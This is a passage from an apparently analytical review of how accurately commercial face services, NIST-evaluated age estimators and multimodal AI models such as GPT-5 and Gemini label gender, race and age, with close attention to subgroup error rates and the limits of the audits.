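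IBM researchers Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) got results very close to the auditors'. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, they rebuilt the benchmark with 1,204 portraits and ran it through IBM's service in the same month as the re-audit, without a confidence threshold. The error rate was 17.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.5% for lighter-skinned men.

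A confidence threshold like IBM's makes the remaining labels more accurate by discarding people. If IBM's pictures were similar to the auditors', the filter must have removed at least 14% of the darker-skinned women to lower their error rate from 16.97% to 3.46%, and more if any of the discarded labels were correct. It probably removed far fewer people from the other subgroups. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A researcher who filters by confidence therefore gets fewer wrong labels but a sample with too few darker-skinned women, and the accuracy figure for the remaining labels does not account for the people removed.

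Filtering also misses the many errors made with high confidence. Muthukumar and colleagues found that IBM's service gave nearly all darker-skinned women an extreme score, whether it labelled them women or men. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), which tested services from Amazon and the American company Clarifai, also reports wrong gender labels with very high confidence. Both services correctly labelled 85% of males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of males in a control group. All the mislabelled males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents, so age may have contributed.

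### Later tests on other faces

Two later projects tested commercial services on photographs that the companies were less likely to have prepared for. In August 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent 7,476 pictures from their FairFace collection, mostly everyday photographs from Flickr, to Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. The set had equal numbers for each combination of race, gender and age group, with about 530 people in each of the fourteen race and gender groups. It excluded people under 20, whose gender was often unclear. The table gives the error for six of the fourteen groups, counting only faces that the service detected.

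| Service | White women | White men | Black women | Black men | Indian women | Indian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2.7% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Amazon | 7.7% | 3.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Face++ | 10.7% | 3.2% | 19.0% | 4.4% | 22.7% | 2.5% |
| IBM | 8.6% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 18.1% | 2.5% |

Face++ mislabelled about 4% of darker-skinned women in the 2018 re-audit and 19% of Black women a year later. Its improvement seems not to have carried over to other pictures, as Raji and Buolamwini had warned might happen. This does not prove that Face++ tuned its software to the parliamentarians in the audit, because everyday pictures are harder to classify in general, and its error rate for White women was also above 10%. Amazon's error rate fell from 31% for darker-skinned women to 10% for Black women. Since the later pictures were harder, Amazon had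 probably improved its classifier in the meantime.

Microsoft's service had low error rates, but the table does not show that it failed to detect 19% of the faces. It missed 26% of Black men, 22% of White men, 20% of Black women and 16% of White women. It would have given a study that drops undetected faces the most accurate labels but the least complete sample, with men more likely than women to be missing.

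In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries, taking the photographs and gender labels from ESPNcricinfo. They placed Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa in the "Global North" and India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies in the "Global South". They also made altered copies of each photograph: with colour noise, blurred, in greyscale or with a face mask added.

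Accuracy ranged from 98.2% for Microsoft to 38.1% for Face++. The gap between men and women reached 38.5 points for Face++ among players from the Global South, compared with at most 10 points for any of the three services among players from the Global North. Women from the Global South were consistently among those labelled least accurately. These are the most extreme results, and the test compared regions rather than skin tones. The researchers chose the countries partly because most players in one group have lighter skin and most in the other have darker skin, but did not use skin-tone labels for individual players. Only 931 of the players were women, including 39 from Bangladesh.

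There is little current evidence on skin tone. Of the four companies in the FairFace test, only Amazon and Face++ still sell gender labels. Researchers cannot simply repeat the original Gender Shades test on the two companies' current software, because the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer gives out the portraits. The League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European data-protection law now covers many of them, and that the League will release the services' original responses instead.

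The 2017 figures are still cited as if they described the whole market. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper on letting people correct the gender that software assigns to them, gives error rates of 0.8% to 34.7% for "famous commercial services" and lists Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. Buolamwini and Gebru did not test Amazon or Clarifai, and the 0.8% figure comes from Face++, which is not on the list.

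### Transgender and non-binary people

The audits by skin tone sorted everyone into women and men, as the services do. In a 2019 study of services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, Scheuerman and colleagues tested a wider range of genders. They measured how often each service's label matched the gender named in a photograph's hashtag. According to the summary in *Fairness through Feedback*, all the services performed consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify non-binary people.

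Gender classifiers fail non-binary people and transgender men and women in different ways. A service that returns only "male" and "female" has a recall of zero for non-binary people, regardless of their appearance or the quality of its training data. A social-media study that uses its labels therefore counts every non-binary person whose face it detects as a man or a woman. For transgender men and women, a correct label is available, but the service assigns the wrong one more often than it does for cisgender men and women.

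The size of that second error depends on the reference label. Annotators who judge only the photograph may make the same mistake as the software, in which case a wrong label counts as correct. Hashtags are closer to how people describe themselves, but only some people choose to post them, so the study's results do not give an error rate that researchers could apply to all transgender users in a random sample.

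### Why the errors differ

The main possible causes of the higher error rates for darker-skinned women are the classifiers' training data, skin tone itself, hair and make-up, and lighting. The audits alone can't separate these causes because the darker-skinned women in the parliament portraits differed from the other groups in several of these ways at once. Experiments that change one factor at a time are better at separating them.

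The choice of training pictures could change both the size and the direction of the gap in accuracy between Black men and Black women. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same type of network on four collections of faces and tested the results on new pictures from tweets, news outlets and protests. The network trained on LFWA+, a collection of newspaper photographs, correctly labeled the gender of 97% of Black men but only 43% of Black women. The one trained on FairFace was right for 96% of Black men and 92% of Black women. The one trained on CelebA, a celebrity collection with more women than men, did better on Black women (92%) than on Black men (82%). Networks trained on small samples of FairFace also beat those trained on the other collections, so the number of training pictures does not fully explain the differences.

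However, the number of pictures from each group is not enough to predict the errors. Buolamwini's thesis includes a fourth, open-source classifier associated with the Adience collection. Lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each make up a little over 40% of Adience, yet the classifier mislabelled 31% of the lighter-skinned women in the parliament portraits and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained a network on CelebA, and theirs was more accurate for men, at 96% for darker-skinned men and 71% for darker-skinned women. The two networks trained on CelebA therefore had opposite biases, but they differed in design and were tested on different pictures.

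To test whether skin tone itself caused the errors, Muthukumar and colleagues digitally lightened the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women in their set, left the rest of the face unchanged, and sent the altered pictures to IBM's service. They used two methods: the first shifted the brightness of all the skin by the same amount, and the second matched the skin to that of a real lighter-skinned person, which looked more natural. If dark skin caused the errors, lightening should have corrected the label for most of the mislabelled women. It did so for five women with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

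The researchers concluded that skin tone has a minimal effect. That is fair for the group as a whole, but the service had mislabelled only about 35 of the darker-skinned women, so the natural method corrected roughly a quarter of the errors. Skin tone seems to have played a small part, and most of the gap must come from something correlated with it. Kärkkäinen and Joo's results support this. In their collection, Indian faces had darker skin than White faces, yet Amazon and Microsoft labelled them more accurately.

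**Hair and make-up.** Nearly all the darker-skinned women whom IBM's service mislabelled had short hair: 29 out of 33, by Muthukumar and colleagues' count. They sorted the women by hair length and found this pattern in the service's accuracy:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| **Darker-skinned women** | 75% | 92% |
| **Lighter-skinned women** | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). These figures imply overall accuracies of about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If the darker-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the lighter-skinned women did, accuracy for them would have risen to about 84%, closing between four and five points of the 15-point gap. This estimate is rough because the paper's main results put accuracy for lighter-skinned women at 98.5%,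 not 95%.

The researchers also trained new classifiers on pictures cropped so tightly that no hair was visible. Darker-skinned women still had the lowest accuracy, at 66% and about 80% in two versions, while accuracy for men was above 90% in both. The researchers took this as evidence that hair is unimportant. The result shows that a gap can arise when hair is not visible, but not that IBM's commercial service made no use of hair, because that service received pictures of the whole head and different classifiers received the cropped ones.

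To study the effect of make-up, Muthukumar and colleagues used a method that finds the parts of a picture that are enough for a network to give a certain label. In their own network, lip and eye make-up strongly favoured the label "woman", and the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks also mattered. They suggest that differences in these features between ethnic groups cause the gap. This is their weakest result as an explanation of the commercial errors, because their network was trained on photographs of celebrities, who often wear make-up, and they could not look inside IBM's service to see whether it worked the same way.

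Cameras' default settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so even portraits taken in the same room may record less detail in darker faces. The South African comparison can't rule this out, and neither can digital lightening, which doesn't restore detail the camera never captured. But in the re-audit, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% on the same portraits. Poor lighting may have made the task harder for the old software, but the portraits must have contained enough information to classify nearly all of these women correctly.

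Training data is the best-supported explanation for the gap, because changing the data changes the gap. The companies also attributed their improvements to changes in training data, but they did not publish enough detail for anyone to confirm this. If most women in the training data have long hair and make-up, a network may learn to treat those features as signs of a woman and then misclassify women who lack them.

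In social-media research, the errors therefore depend on more than skin tone. Such a service would probably mislabel a larger share of the women in a sample of short-haired athletes than in a sample of beauty bloggers, even if both groups had the same range of skin tones. A study comparing the two groups' posts would then have a different error rate for each group.

### How the choice of skin-tone scale affects the results

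An audit by skin tone also depends on skin tone labels, which contain errors too. The Fitzpatrick scale is meant to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not how it looks. Three of its six types cover people who would be perceived as White, leaving three for everyone else. Some newer datasets instead use the Monk scale, which has ten tones and describes how skin looks.

Skin-tone scales with more steps allow finer distinctions, but annotators disagree more often. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,564 people on the Monk scale and had two more annotators label 1,000 of them. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Lighting is a major difficulty, and Matias and colleagues note that a person with the darkest tone on the scale can appear to have the third-lightest under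 intense light.

Random mistakes in skin-tone labels make the gap in gender-label errors between skin-tone groups look smaller than it is. Suppose that a service mislabels the gender of 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 9.8% of lighter-skinned women, as Face++ did in 2017, and that an audit has equal numbers of each. If the annotators put a random one in ten women from each group in the wrong skin group, the measured error rates would be 32.0% and 12.3%, and the measured gap would be 19.8 points instead of 24.7. The effect of mistakes that depend on lighting is harder to predict, since the light may affect both the skin-tone label and the service's gender label.

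Some researchers avoid annotators by calculating skin tone from the pixels. A common measure, the individual typology angle (ITA), combines how light the skin is with how yellow or blue it is:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Here L\* is lightness and b\* is the position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. The formula leaves out the balance between red and green, and bright light raises the angle.

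*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) compared ITA with a method that uses lightness and hue. It tested a classifier of facial emotions rather than gender, but the problem is the same. Both analyses used the same classifier outputs and differed only in how they assigned faces to light, medium and dark groups. For the emotion "surprise", precision in the dark group was 83% with ITA and 12% with the other method. The gap is partly due to small numbers, since the lightness-and-hue method put only 52 of the 2,864 test pictures in the dark group, spread over eight emotions. Even so, the result of an audit with few dark-skinned faces may depend on how it measured skin tone.

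This problem affects *Gender Shades* less than most audits, because it chose countries where most people's skin tones are near the ends of the scale, so few people were borderline cases. The same design makes its error rates harder to apply elsewhere. According to Buolamwini's thesis, 266 of the 281 darker-skinned women were members of African parliaments. Black women who use Twitter in the United States have a wider range of skin tones and different hairstyles, ages and photographs, so the error rate for them could be well above or below the 34.5% that Face++ had in the 2017 test.

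## Errors in race and age labels

Race labels are harder to audit than gender labels because few services have offered them, racial categories differ between tools and countries, and the reference label is often an annotator's impression of a photograph. The main published evidence on the race labels of Face++ comes from three small tests that used 450 pictures in total.

### What three categories leave out

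Face++ labelled every face White, Black or Asian, including those of Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Indigenous and mixed-race users. The US census asks about Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic person may be White, Black or neither. A Face++ label therefore does not show whether someone is Hispanic. Chakraborty and colleagues list the missing ethnicity label as a limitation, as does *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017), which used the same data.

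Neither paper shows which labels Hispanic or mixed-race users received, but the totals suggest that some may have been labelled Asian. Face++ labelled 18.3% of the Twitter sample Asian, compared with 4.8% of US residents in the census figures that Chakraborty and colleagues used. They concluded that Asian people were far more common on Twitter than in the country. However, White, Black and Asian residents make up only 90% of the census population, whereas the three labels cover everyone in the Twitter sample. In the paper's own check, 21% of race labels were wrong, which would be enough to produce the whole excess of 13.5 points.

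Women were 61% of the users labelled Asian but 52% of those labelled White or Black. Asian women may have been especially likely to post a clear portrait, or Face++ may have been more likely to label a woman's face Asian than a man's.

The 100 celebrities in Jung and colleagues' test set were all White, Black or Asian, according to the website that supplied their details. The test's accuracy figure therefore does not measure performance on people outside those three categories.

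### Three accuracy figures for Face++

The table compares the three tests. The last column gives the accuracy of a trivial classifier that labels everybody White. For the two Twitter tests, this accuracy is an estimate based on Face++'s own count of White users.

| Test | Pictures | Source of the reference label | Categories | Face++ accuracy | Everybody labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
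| Jung and colleagues | 100 celebrity portraits | Celebrity website, checked against other sources | White, Black, Asian | 93% | 33% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 100 Twitter profile pictures | Majority of three volunteers | White, Black, Asian | 79% | About 68% |
| Huang and colleagues | 250 Twitter profile pictures | Majority of three crowd workers | White, non-white | 88% | About 69% |

The gap between 93% and 79% is too large to be due to chance. The celebrity portraits were clear, and the website had already placed each person in a category. The Twitter pictures were chosen at random, so they could include poorly lit or ambiguous faces. Chakraborty and colleagues do not say whether their volunteers could choose a label other than Face++'s three.

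Face++ avoided about 90% of the errors that labelling everybody White would have produced on the celebrities, but only about a third of them on the Twitter pictures in the second test.

The 88% reflects an easier task, since classifiers usually score higher when choosing between two categories than among three. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* lists two image classifiers from one research group that had F1 scores of 0.95 with two race categories and 0.84 with three. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

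The 88% is also an average over five languages, and the mostly white Italian and Polish samples raise it. Accuracy was 90% for English, 82% for Spanish and 78% for Portuguese, where the labels split almost evenly between white and non-white. The average for those three languages is 83%. With 50 pictures per language, the true figure for Portuguese could be between 64% and 88%.

Many of the Spanish- and Portuguese-language users probably lived in Latin America, where it is hard to classify people as white or non-white from a photograph. The crowd workers agreed on race only 80% of the time, compared with 98% for gender. Huang and colleagues say they sorted Face++'s output into four categories, including Latino, although the other two papers list no such label. Their test used only white and non-white, so it did not measure how well a Latino label worked.

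### Whether accuracy is lower for non-white groups

*Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* found accuracies from 45% to 93% across the studies that measured it, and "significantly lower accuracy identifying non-white race categories". Much of the evidence for that conclusion has nothing to do with face-based software:

- **Names.** One classifier that used surnames identified 94% of White users but 33% of Black users.
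- **Tweets and accounts followed.** One classifier had an F1 score of 0.90 for White users, 0.63 for Black users, 0.28 for Hispanic users and 0.25 for Asian users.
- **Hand coding.** In one study, people who read profiles and tweets were right for about 90% of Black and White users but only 45% to 60% of Hispanic and Asian users.

The F1 scores partly reflect group size, since precision tends to fall when a group makes up a small part of the sample. One exception to the pattern is a classifier that did better for African Americans than for White users when tested against users' own survey answers.

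The best evidence on face-based classifiers comes from the networks that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on three collections of photographs. The table gives the networks' accuracy in labeling people in FairFace test pictures as White, Black, Asian or Indian.

| Collection used for training | White faces | Non-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| UTKFace | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| LFWA+ | 87.9% | 54.1% |

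The same networks also labeled race more accurately for White faces when the researchers tested them on pictures from the other two collections. The network trained on FairFace still had an 18-point gap between White and non-white faces, even though that collection is balanced by race. Its gender labels were about 94% accurate for both groups.

These were the researchers' own networks, not commercial products. None of the three tests of Face++ gives its accuracy separately by race. Jung and colleagues recorded seven errors among 100 celebrities, so accuracy for the 33 Black celebrities could have been anywhere from 79%, if all seven errors were in that group, to 100%. The lower accuracy in the more mixed language samples is consistent with a gap between racial groups, but the languages also differ in other ways.

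### Perceived and self-identified race

Annotators label perceived race, which may differ from self-identified race. The scoping review cites research showing that people recognise members of their own race more readily, so the make-up of the annotation team can affect the reference labels. In the study above, hand coders found Black users easier to classify because they more often stated their race in words. A coder with only a profile picture would not have those statements.

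Agreement with annotators can therefore be well above or below agreement with self-identification. Suppose that a classifier matches the annotators for 79% of users and the annotators match self-identification for 90%. The classifier could then match self-identification for anywhere from 69% to 89% of users. The figure would be 69% if the classifier repeated every annotator error, and 89% if it labeled all the users the annotators got wrong as those users identify.

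The tests of Face++ do not show where it falls in such a range. The closest attempt in the review added another classifier to Face++ and reached 83.8% accuracy, but it was tested against users' stated nationality rather than their race.

Huang and colleagues defend inferred labels by arguing that a hate-speech detector is biased if it treats the labelled groups differently, even if those groups do not match race exactly. This is a reasonable way to show that some bias exists, but it does not justify describing the result as a difference between White and non-white people, because the software may have sorted users partly by lighting, age or hairstyle.

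### Whether datasets mean the same thing by "White"

Researchers might use another tool to avoid Face++'s particular categories. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether category names mean the same thing in different collections of faces. They trained the same type of network on each of four collections with labels for White, Black, Asian and South Asian faces. They then used each network's predictions as a stand-in for the rules by which that collection's annotators had assigned race. If the rules were the same across collections, the four networks should give the same face the same label.

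Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Average kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The lowest single value was 0.44, for the White faces in FairFace.

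A category can have high agreement and still leave out people it should cover. Khan and Fu collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region, and ran them through the same four networks.

| Region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
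| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so small differences mean little, but the gaps within regions are large. Khan and Fu argue that the collections contain mostly people who fit a stereotype of their race. They think the networks' labels agree for Black faces partly because the people labeled Black in the collections are a narrow group, mainly of West and Central African descent.

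Another explanation is that each network had seen too few faces like those it got wrong. To test this, Khan and Fu split each collection into three and trained a network on each part. For three of the four collections, networks trained on separate parts of one collection agreed with one another more than the four networks trained on full collections did, despite having a third of the data. They concluded that the collections follow conflicting rules about race. Averaged over all the collections, however, kappa rose by a modest 0.02 to 0.07. Pictures from one source also tend to share a style, which could raise agreement without any shared rule about race.

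The results for individuals matter more for social-media studies. Two of the collections have several photographs of each person, and the networks' labels conflicted for some people in picture after picture but matched almost completely for others. Better lighting or a second profile picture would not have resolved the conflicts. Disagreement that varies with ethnic background is a form of systematic misclassification.

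### What seven categories changed

Kärkkäinen and Joo gave Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Latino and Indian faces separate categories in FairFace. Two other collections, UTKFace and LFWA+, put Middle Eastern faces under White and did not separate East Asian from Southeast Asian faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo chose race over skin tone because measured skin colour could not separate some groups, such as East Asian and White people.

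Kärkkäinen and Joo drew a first sample of 7,125 faces at random from a public collection of Flickr photographs, instead of searching for celebrities or phrases such as "Asian boy", which tends to return typical examples. They used the sample to estimate the racial make-up of each country's pictures, then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country. They stopped taking any from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces.

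FairFace's variety seems to have helped. In Khan and Fu's tests, the network trained on FairFace correctly labeled 81% of faces in the other three collections, compared with 72% for the network that did worst on collections it wasn't trained on. Networks trained on the other collections generally made the most errors on FairFace's pictures.

Using seven race labels still leaves the problem of the reference label. When three annotators each gave a face a different race, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent it to three more, and discarded it if the new annotators did not agree either. The training and test pictures therefore lack the most ambiguous faces, while a Twitter sample still contains them.

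The Latino category is especially doubtful, because even the hand coders in the scoping review, who could also read tweets and profiles, were wrong about roughly half of Hispanic and Asian users. With a Latino category, a study doesn't have to count every Hispanic user as White, Black or Asian, but the share of users it labels Latino may still be far from the share who would describe themselves that way.

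### Age labels in the 2018 comparison

Age has a definite true value, so errors in age labels are easier to measure. Jung and colleagues tested whether four services put faces in the right age band. The bands for Twitter pictures ran from 13–17 to 65 and over. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Test pictures | Face++ | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrity portraits | 28% | 53% | 35% | 37% |
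| 52,478 photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia | 34% | 37% | 30% | 45% |
| 94 Twitter profile pictures | 41% | 36% | 36% | 66% |
| All pictures | 34% | 37% | 30% | 45% |

Overall, all four services labeled age wrongly more often than correctly, although this result comes almost entirely from the large IMDb and Wikipedia collection. Microsoft did better on Twitter pictures, labeling 66% correctly, but those faces were unusually easy. The 94 test pictures came from the 165 profile pictures, out of 1,000, for which all the crowd workers agreed on the age band. They all agreed on gender far more often.

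Jung and colleagues report that every service tended to overestimate the age of young people, but they do not give figures for each age band. Microsoft's estimates were on average 5.2 years too low for the celebrities, a third of whom were 55 or older, and 2.7 years too high for the IMDb and Wikipedia photographs. Averages over all ages can hide errors because, if a service overestimates the ages of young people and underestimates those of old people, the errors partly cancel but still put both groups in the wrong bands.

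Wider age bands make age labels more accurate. Chakraborty and colleagues used four bands, including 20–39 and 40–64, and the labels matched their volunteers' judgements 68% of the time. This rose to 83% when they accepted either neighbouring band for people whose estimated age range crossed a boundary. The volunteers also had trouble judging age, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.58. An and Weber, who used six age groups, also found age labels less accurate than gender labels.

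Unlike the race labels, age labels in the FairFace experiments were no less accurate for non-white people. The network trained on FairFace predicted the correct age group for 60% of White faces and 61% of non-white faces.

### Age estimation now

Laws that require websites and shops to check customers' ages have created a market for age-estimation software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates this software, and developers can submit new versions. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested the first six algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The photographs come with recorded ages, so the test does not depend on annotators' guesses.

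NIST's main measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates fall above or below the true age. On the visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, cites a NIST figure of 3.08 years.

An error of three years matters if a study sorts people into age bands. If ages are spread evenly within a band and no error exceeds the band's width, the share of people placed in the wrong band is the mean absolute error divided by the width. With a mean absolute error of 3.1 years, that share is 31% for a ten-year band such as 25–34, 44% for the seven-year band 18–24, and about 16% for a twenty-year band.

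Error also depends heavily on the type of photograph. Among people aged 18 to 24 in the August 2025 edition, the algorithm idemia-001 had an error of 2.1 years on arrest photographs and 2.8 on visa photographs, while inbut-000 had errors of 2.8 and 10.5 years. The border photographs are probably the closest to profile pictures, since NIST describes them as webcam images, often with turned heads and poor lighting. The algorithm incode-000 was off by 4.5 years on border photographs and 2.7 on arrest photographs.

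Hanaoka and colleagues warn that one overall error figure "hides variation across sex and ethnicity". In the first round of results, NIST found that errors were almost always larger for women. NIST compares ethnic groups indirectly, by region of birth (East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia or South Asia).

These gaps are narrowing among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers the May 15, 2026 edition. The developer Innovatrics brought its error for East African men and women below 3.5 years and also had low errors for men from East Asia, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Cognitec reduced its error for East African women.

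The direction of the errors can also differ by sex. The Onfido algorithm wrongly placed 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women below an age limit they had reached. Both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded. Dermalog's algorithm had the lowest rate of the opposite error, classifying 1.7% of under-age people as 25 or older.

Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the rankings of age-estimation algorithms change with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit. A researcher studying small profile pictures of teenagers might therefore need a different algorithm from a shop checking the ages of customers buying alcohol.

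The progress is weak evidence about the accuracy of age labels in existing Twitter studies. None of the four services from the 2018 comparison appears in the August 2025 edition, so it provides no data on their current errors by sex and region of birth. Region of birth is also a poor substitute for race in the United States. Neither a Black user born in Chicago nor a Hispanic user born in Mexico belongs to any of NIST's six regions.

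## Multimodal AI models as demographic labellers

Researchers can now get demographic labels from general-purpose AI models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which accept pictures as well as text. A face service returns a fixed set of fields for each face it detects, whereas a general model follows a prompt in which the researcher sets the categories and the form of the answer. The researcher can also supply the account's name, biography and posts, so the model can still use the name to label an account that the one-face rule would have dropped because its profile picture shows a dog.

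The prompt also determines whether there is a Hispanic category and whether the model may answer "unknown", so two studies that use the same model with different prompts may label the same person differently. Unlike a dedicated face classifier, a general model writes its confidence score as part of its answer, if the prompt asks for one.

General models make few gender errors overall in the tests published so far, but those tests contain almost no evidence on whether darker-skinned women still get more of the wrong labels.

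### 263 profiles and five levels of input

In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test on social-media accounts. They collected 263 English-language profiles from X whose owners appeared to live in the United States. They searched for posts such as "turning 25", which gave a good check on age, and withheld those posts from the model. Two trained annotators labelled each profile, and a third settled disagreements.

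OpenAI's GPT-5 then labelled the profiles under five conditions. The first four provided progressively more text, and the fifth added the profile picture. GPT-5 was prompted to reason step by step about the clues, then choose one of six age groups, male or female, and one of five race categories, answering "unknown" rather than guessing. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Input | Gender | Race | Age group | All three |
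|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 94% | 69% | 35% | 23% |
| Plus biography | 94% | 72% | 44% | 30% |
| Plus one post | 95% | 77% | 51% | 40% |
| Plus two more posts | 97% | 80% | 52% | 41% |
| Plus profile picture | 98% | 85% | 58% | 49% |

Names alone were enough for most gender labels, and adding all the other material corrected only about 11 more users. Race labels depended more on the other material, and text accounted for 11 of the 16 points gained. All three labels were right for only 49% of users, mainly because of errors in age. A study that reports on middle-aged Black women, as the trending-topics study did, needs all three labels to be right.

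The last row shows results from GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5. Yang and colleagues write that they used it because GPT-5's programming interface did not accept images. Both the input and the model changed, so the picture alone may have contributed more or less than the five-point gain in race accuracy.

The annotation method also favours the model. Annotators judged race mainly from selfies, supported by self-descriptions such as "Latina mom", and gender from pronouns, first names and selfies. The model received much of the same evidence. A high score therefore shows agreement with the annotators' judgements, which may not always match how the users identify.

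The researchers replaced any user whose age, gender or race was unclear, which removed the profiles for which "unknown" would often have been the best answer. The results table also omits the number of "unknown" answers, so the study does not show whether the model used that option sensibly. Accuracy would probably be lower in an ordinary sample of accounts, which includes ambiguous profiles.

### The M3 model on the same profiles

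M3, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, combined pictures with text before general models did. It labels age and gender, but not race, from a username, display name, biography and profile picture. Yang and colleagues ran M3 on the profiles in their study and gave the GPT model the same four inputs and M3's three broad age groups.

M3 classified gender correctly for 94% of users and age group for 51%. The GPT model reached 98% and 66%. M3 made about 16 gender errors and the GPT model about five. The paper calls the GPT model GPT-5, but the inputs included profile pictures, so it was presumably GPT-4o again. M3 with a picture and a biography did no better than GPT-5 had done with names alone.

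The paper also reports a joint accuracy of 40% for M3, which is impossible given its other figures. If 94% of the gender labels and 51% of the age labels are correct, both labels must be correct for at least 45% of users. The separate results for age and gender may still be sound, but the joint figure is not a valid basis for comparing the models.

The comparison does not show which model has the smaller gap between groups. M3's 16 errors could be spread evenly across groups while the GPT model's five all involve people from one group, or the reverse.

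### What 263 profiles can show about subgroups

In Yang and colleagues' sample, 35 of the 60 combinations of age, gender and race have three users or fewer, and there is only one man aged 65 or over in the "Other" race category. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that the sample supports fair evaluation across combinations of traits, because every combination contains someone.

Adding up the age groups gives larger numbers:

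| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 13 | 23 | 27 | 14 | 40 |
| **Men** | 15 | 45 | 26 | 11 | 49 |

The paper does not report gender accuracy for these ten groups. The rounded figure of 98% correct on 263 labels means there were between four and six gender errors. If there were six and all of them were in labels for Black women, accuracy would be 74% for Black women and 100% for everyone else.

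Even if all 23 Black women were labelled correctly, the true error rate for Black women could still be about 12%, by the same reasoning as for the check on 100 pictures. That is higher than the 10% error rate of Amazon's face service for Black women on the FairFace pictures in 2019. The groups tested may be even smaller, since one passage in the paper describes only 120 of the profiles as manually labelled for the accuracy test, while the results refer to all 263.

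The paper also reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so the 25 people in the "Other" category count for as much as the 89 White people. This makes macro-F1 more informative than accuracy about small groups. For race, it was 0.79 with all the inputs, below the accuracy of 85%, which suggests that the model did worse on some of the smaller categories. Average recall, the mean of the recall for each category, has the same advantage.

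Neither measure shows results for gender and race together. In the extreme case above, with six Black women labelled as men and no other errors, recall would be 95% for women and 100% for men, an average of 97%. Macro-F1 for gender would be 0.98, the figure Yang and colleagues report. Their results are therefore compatible with a model that mislabels a quarter of the Black women in the sample and nobody else. Nothing suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require results broken down by both race and gender.

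### Tests on collections of faces

Collections of labelled faces are large enough to fill such a table, and several groups have tested general models on them. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models whose weights are free to download. The images came from two video collections, with 120 samples per demographic group.

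Gemini labelled gender correctly for 97% of people in one collection and 98% in the other. It was more accurate for men in the first (99% against 94%) and slightly more accurate for women in the second (98% against 97%), so neither gender had a consistent advantage. High accuracy on one collection does not guarantee high accuracy on another. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal was 95% accurate on the first collection but 49% accurate on the second, about the same as random guessing.

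Elobaid also asked the models for each person's Fitzpatrick skin type and accepted answers that were one type off. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni labelled 99.8% of the people in the second collection type III. It still scored 50%, because that answer was accepted for people of types II, III and IV. Gemini scored 88%. Researchers could not use Qwen's skin-type labels to audit gender labels by skin tone.

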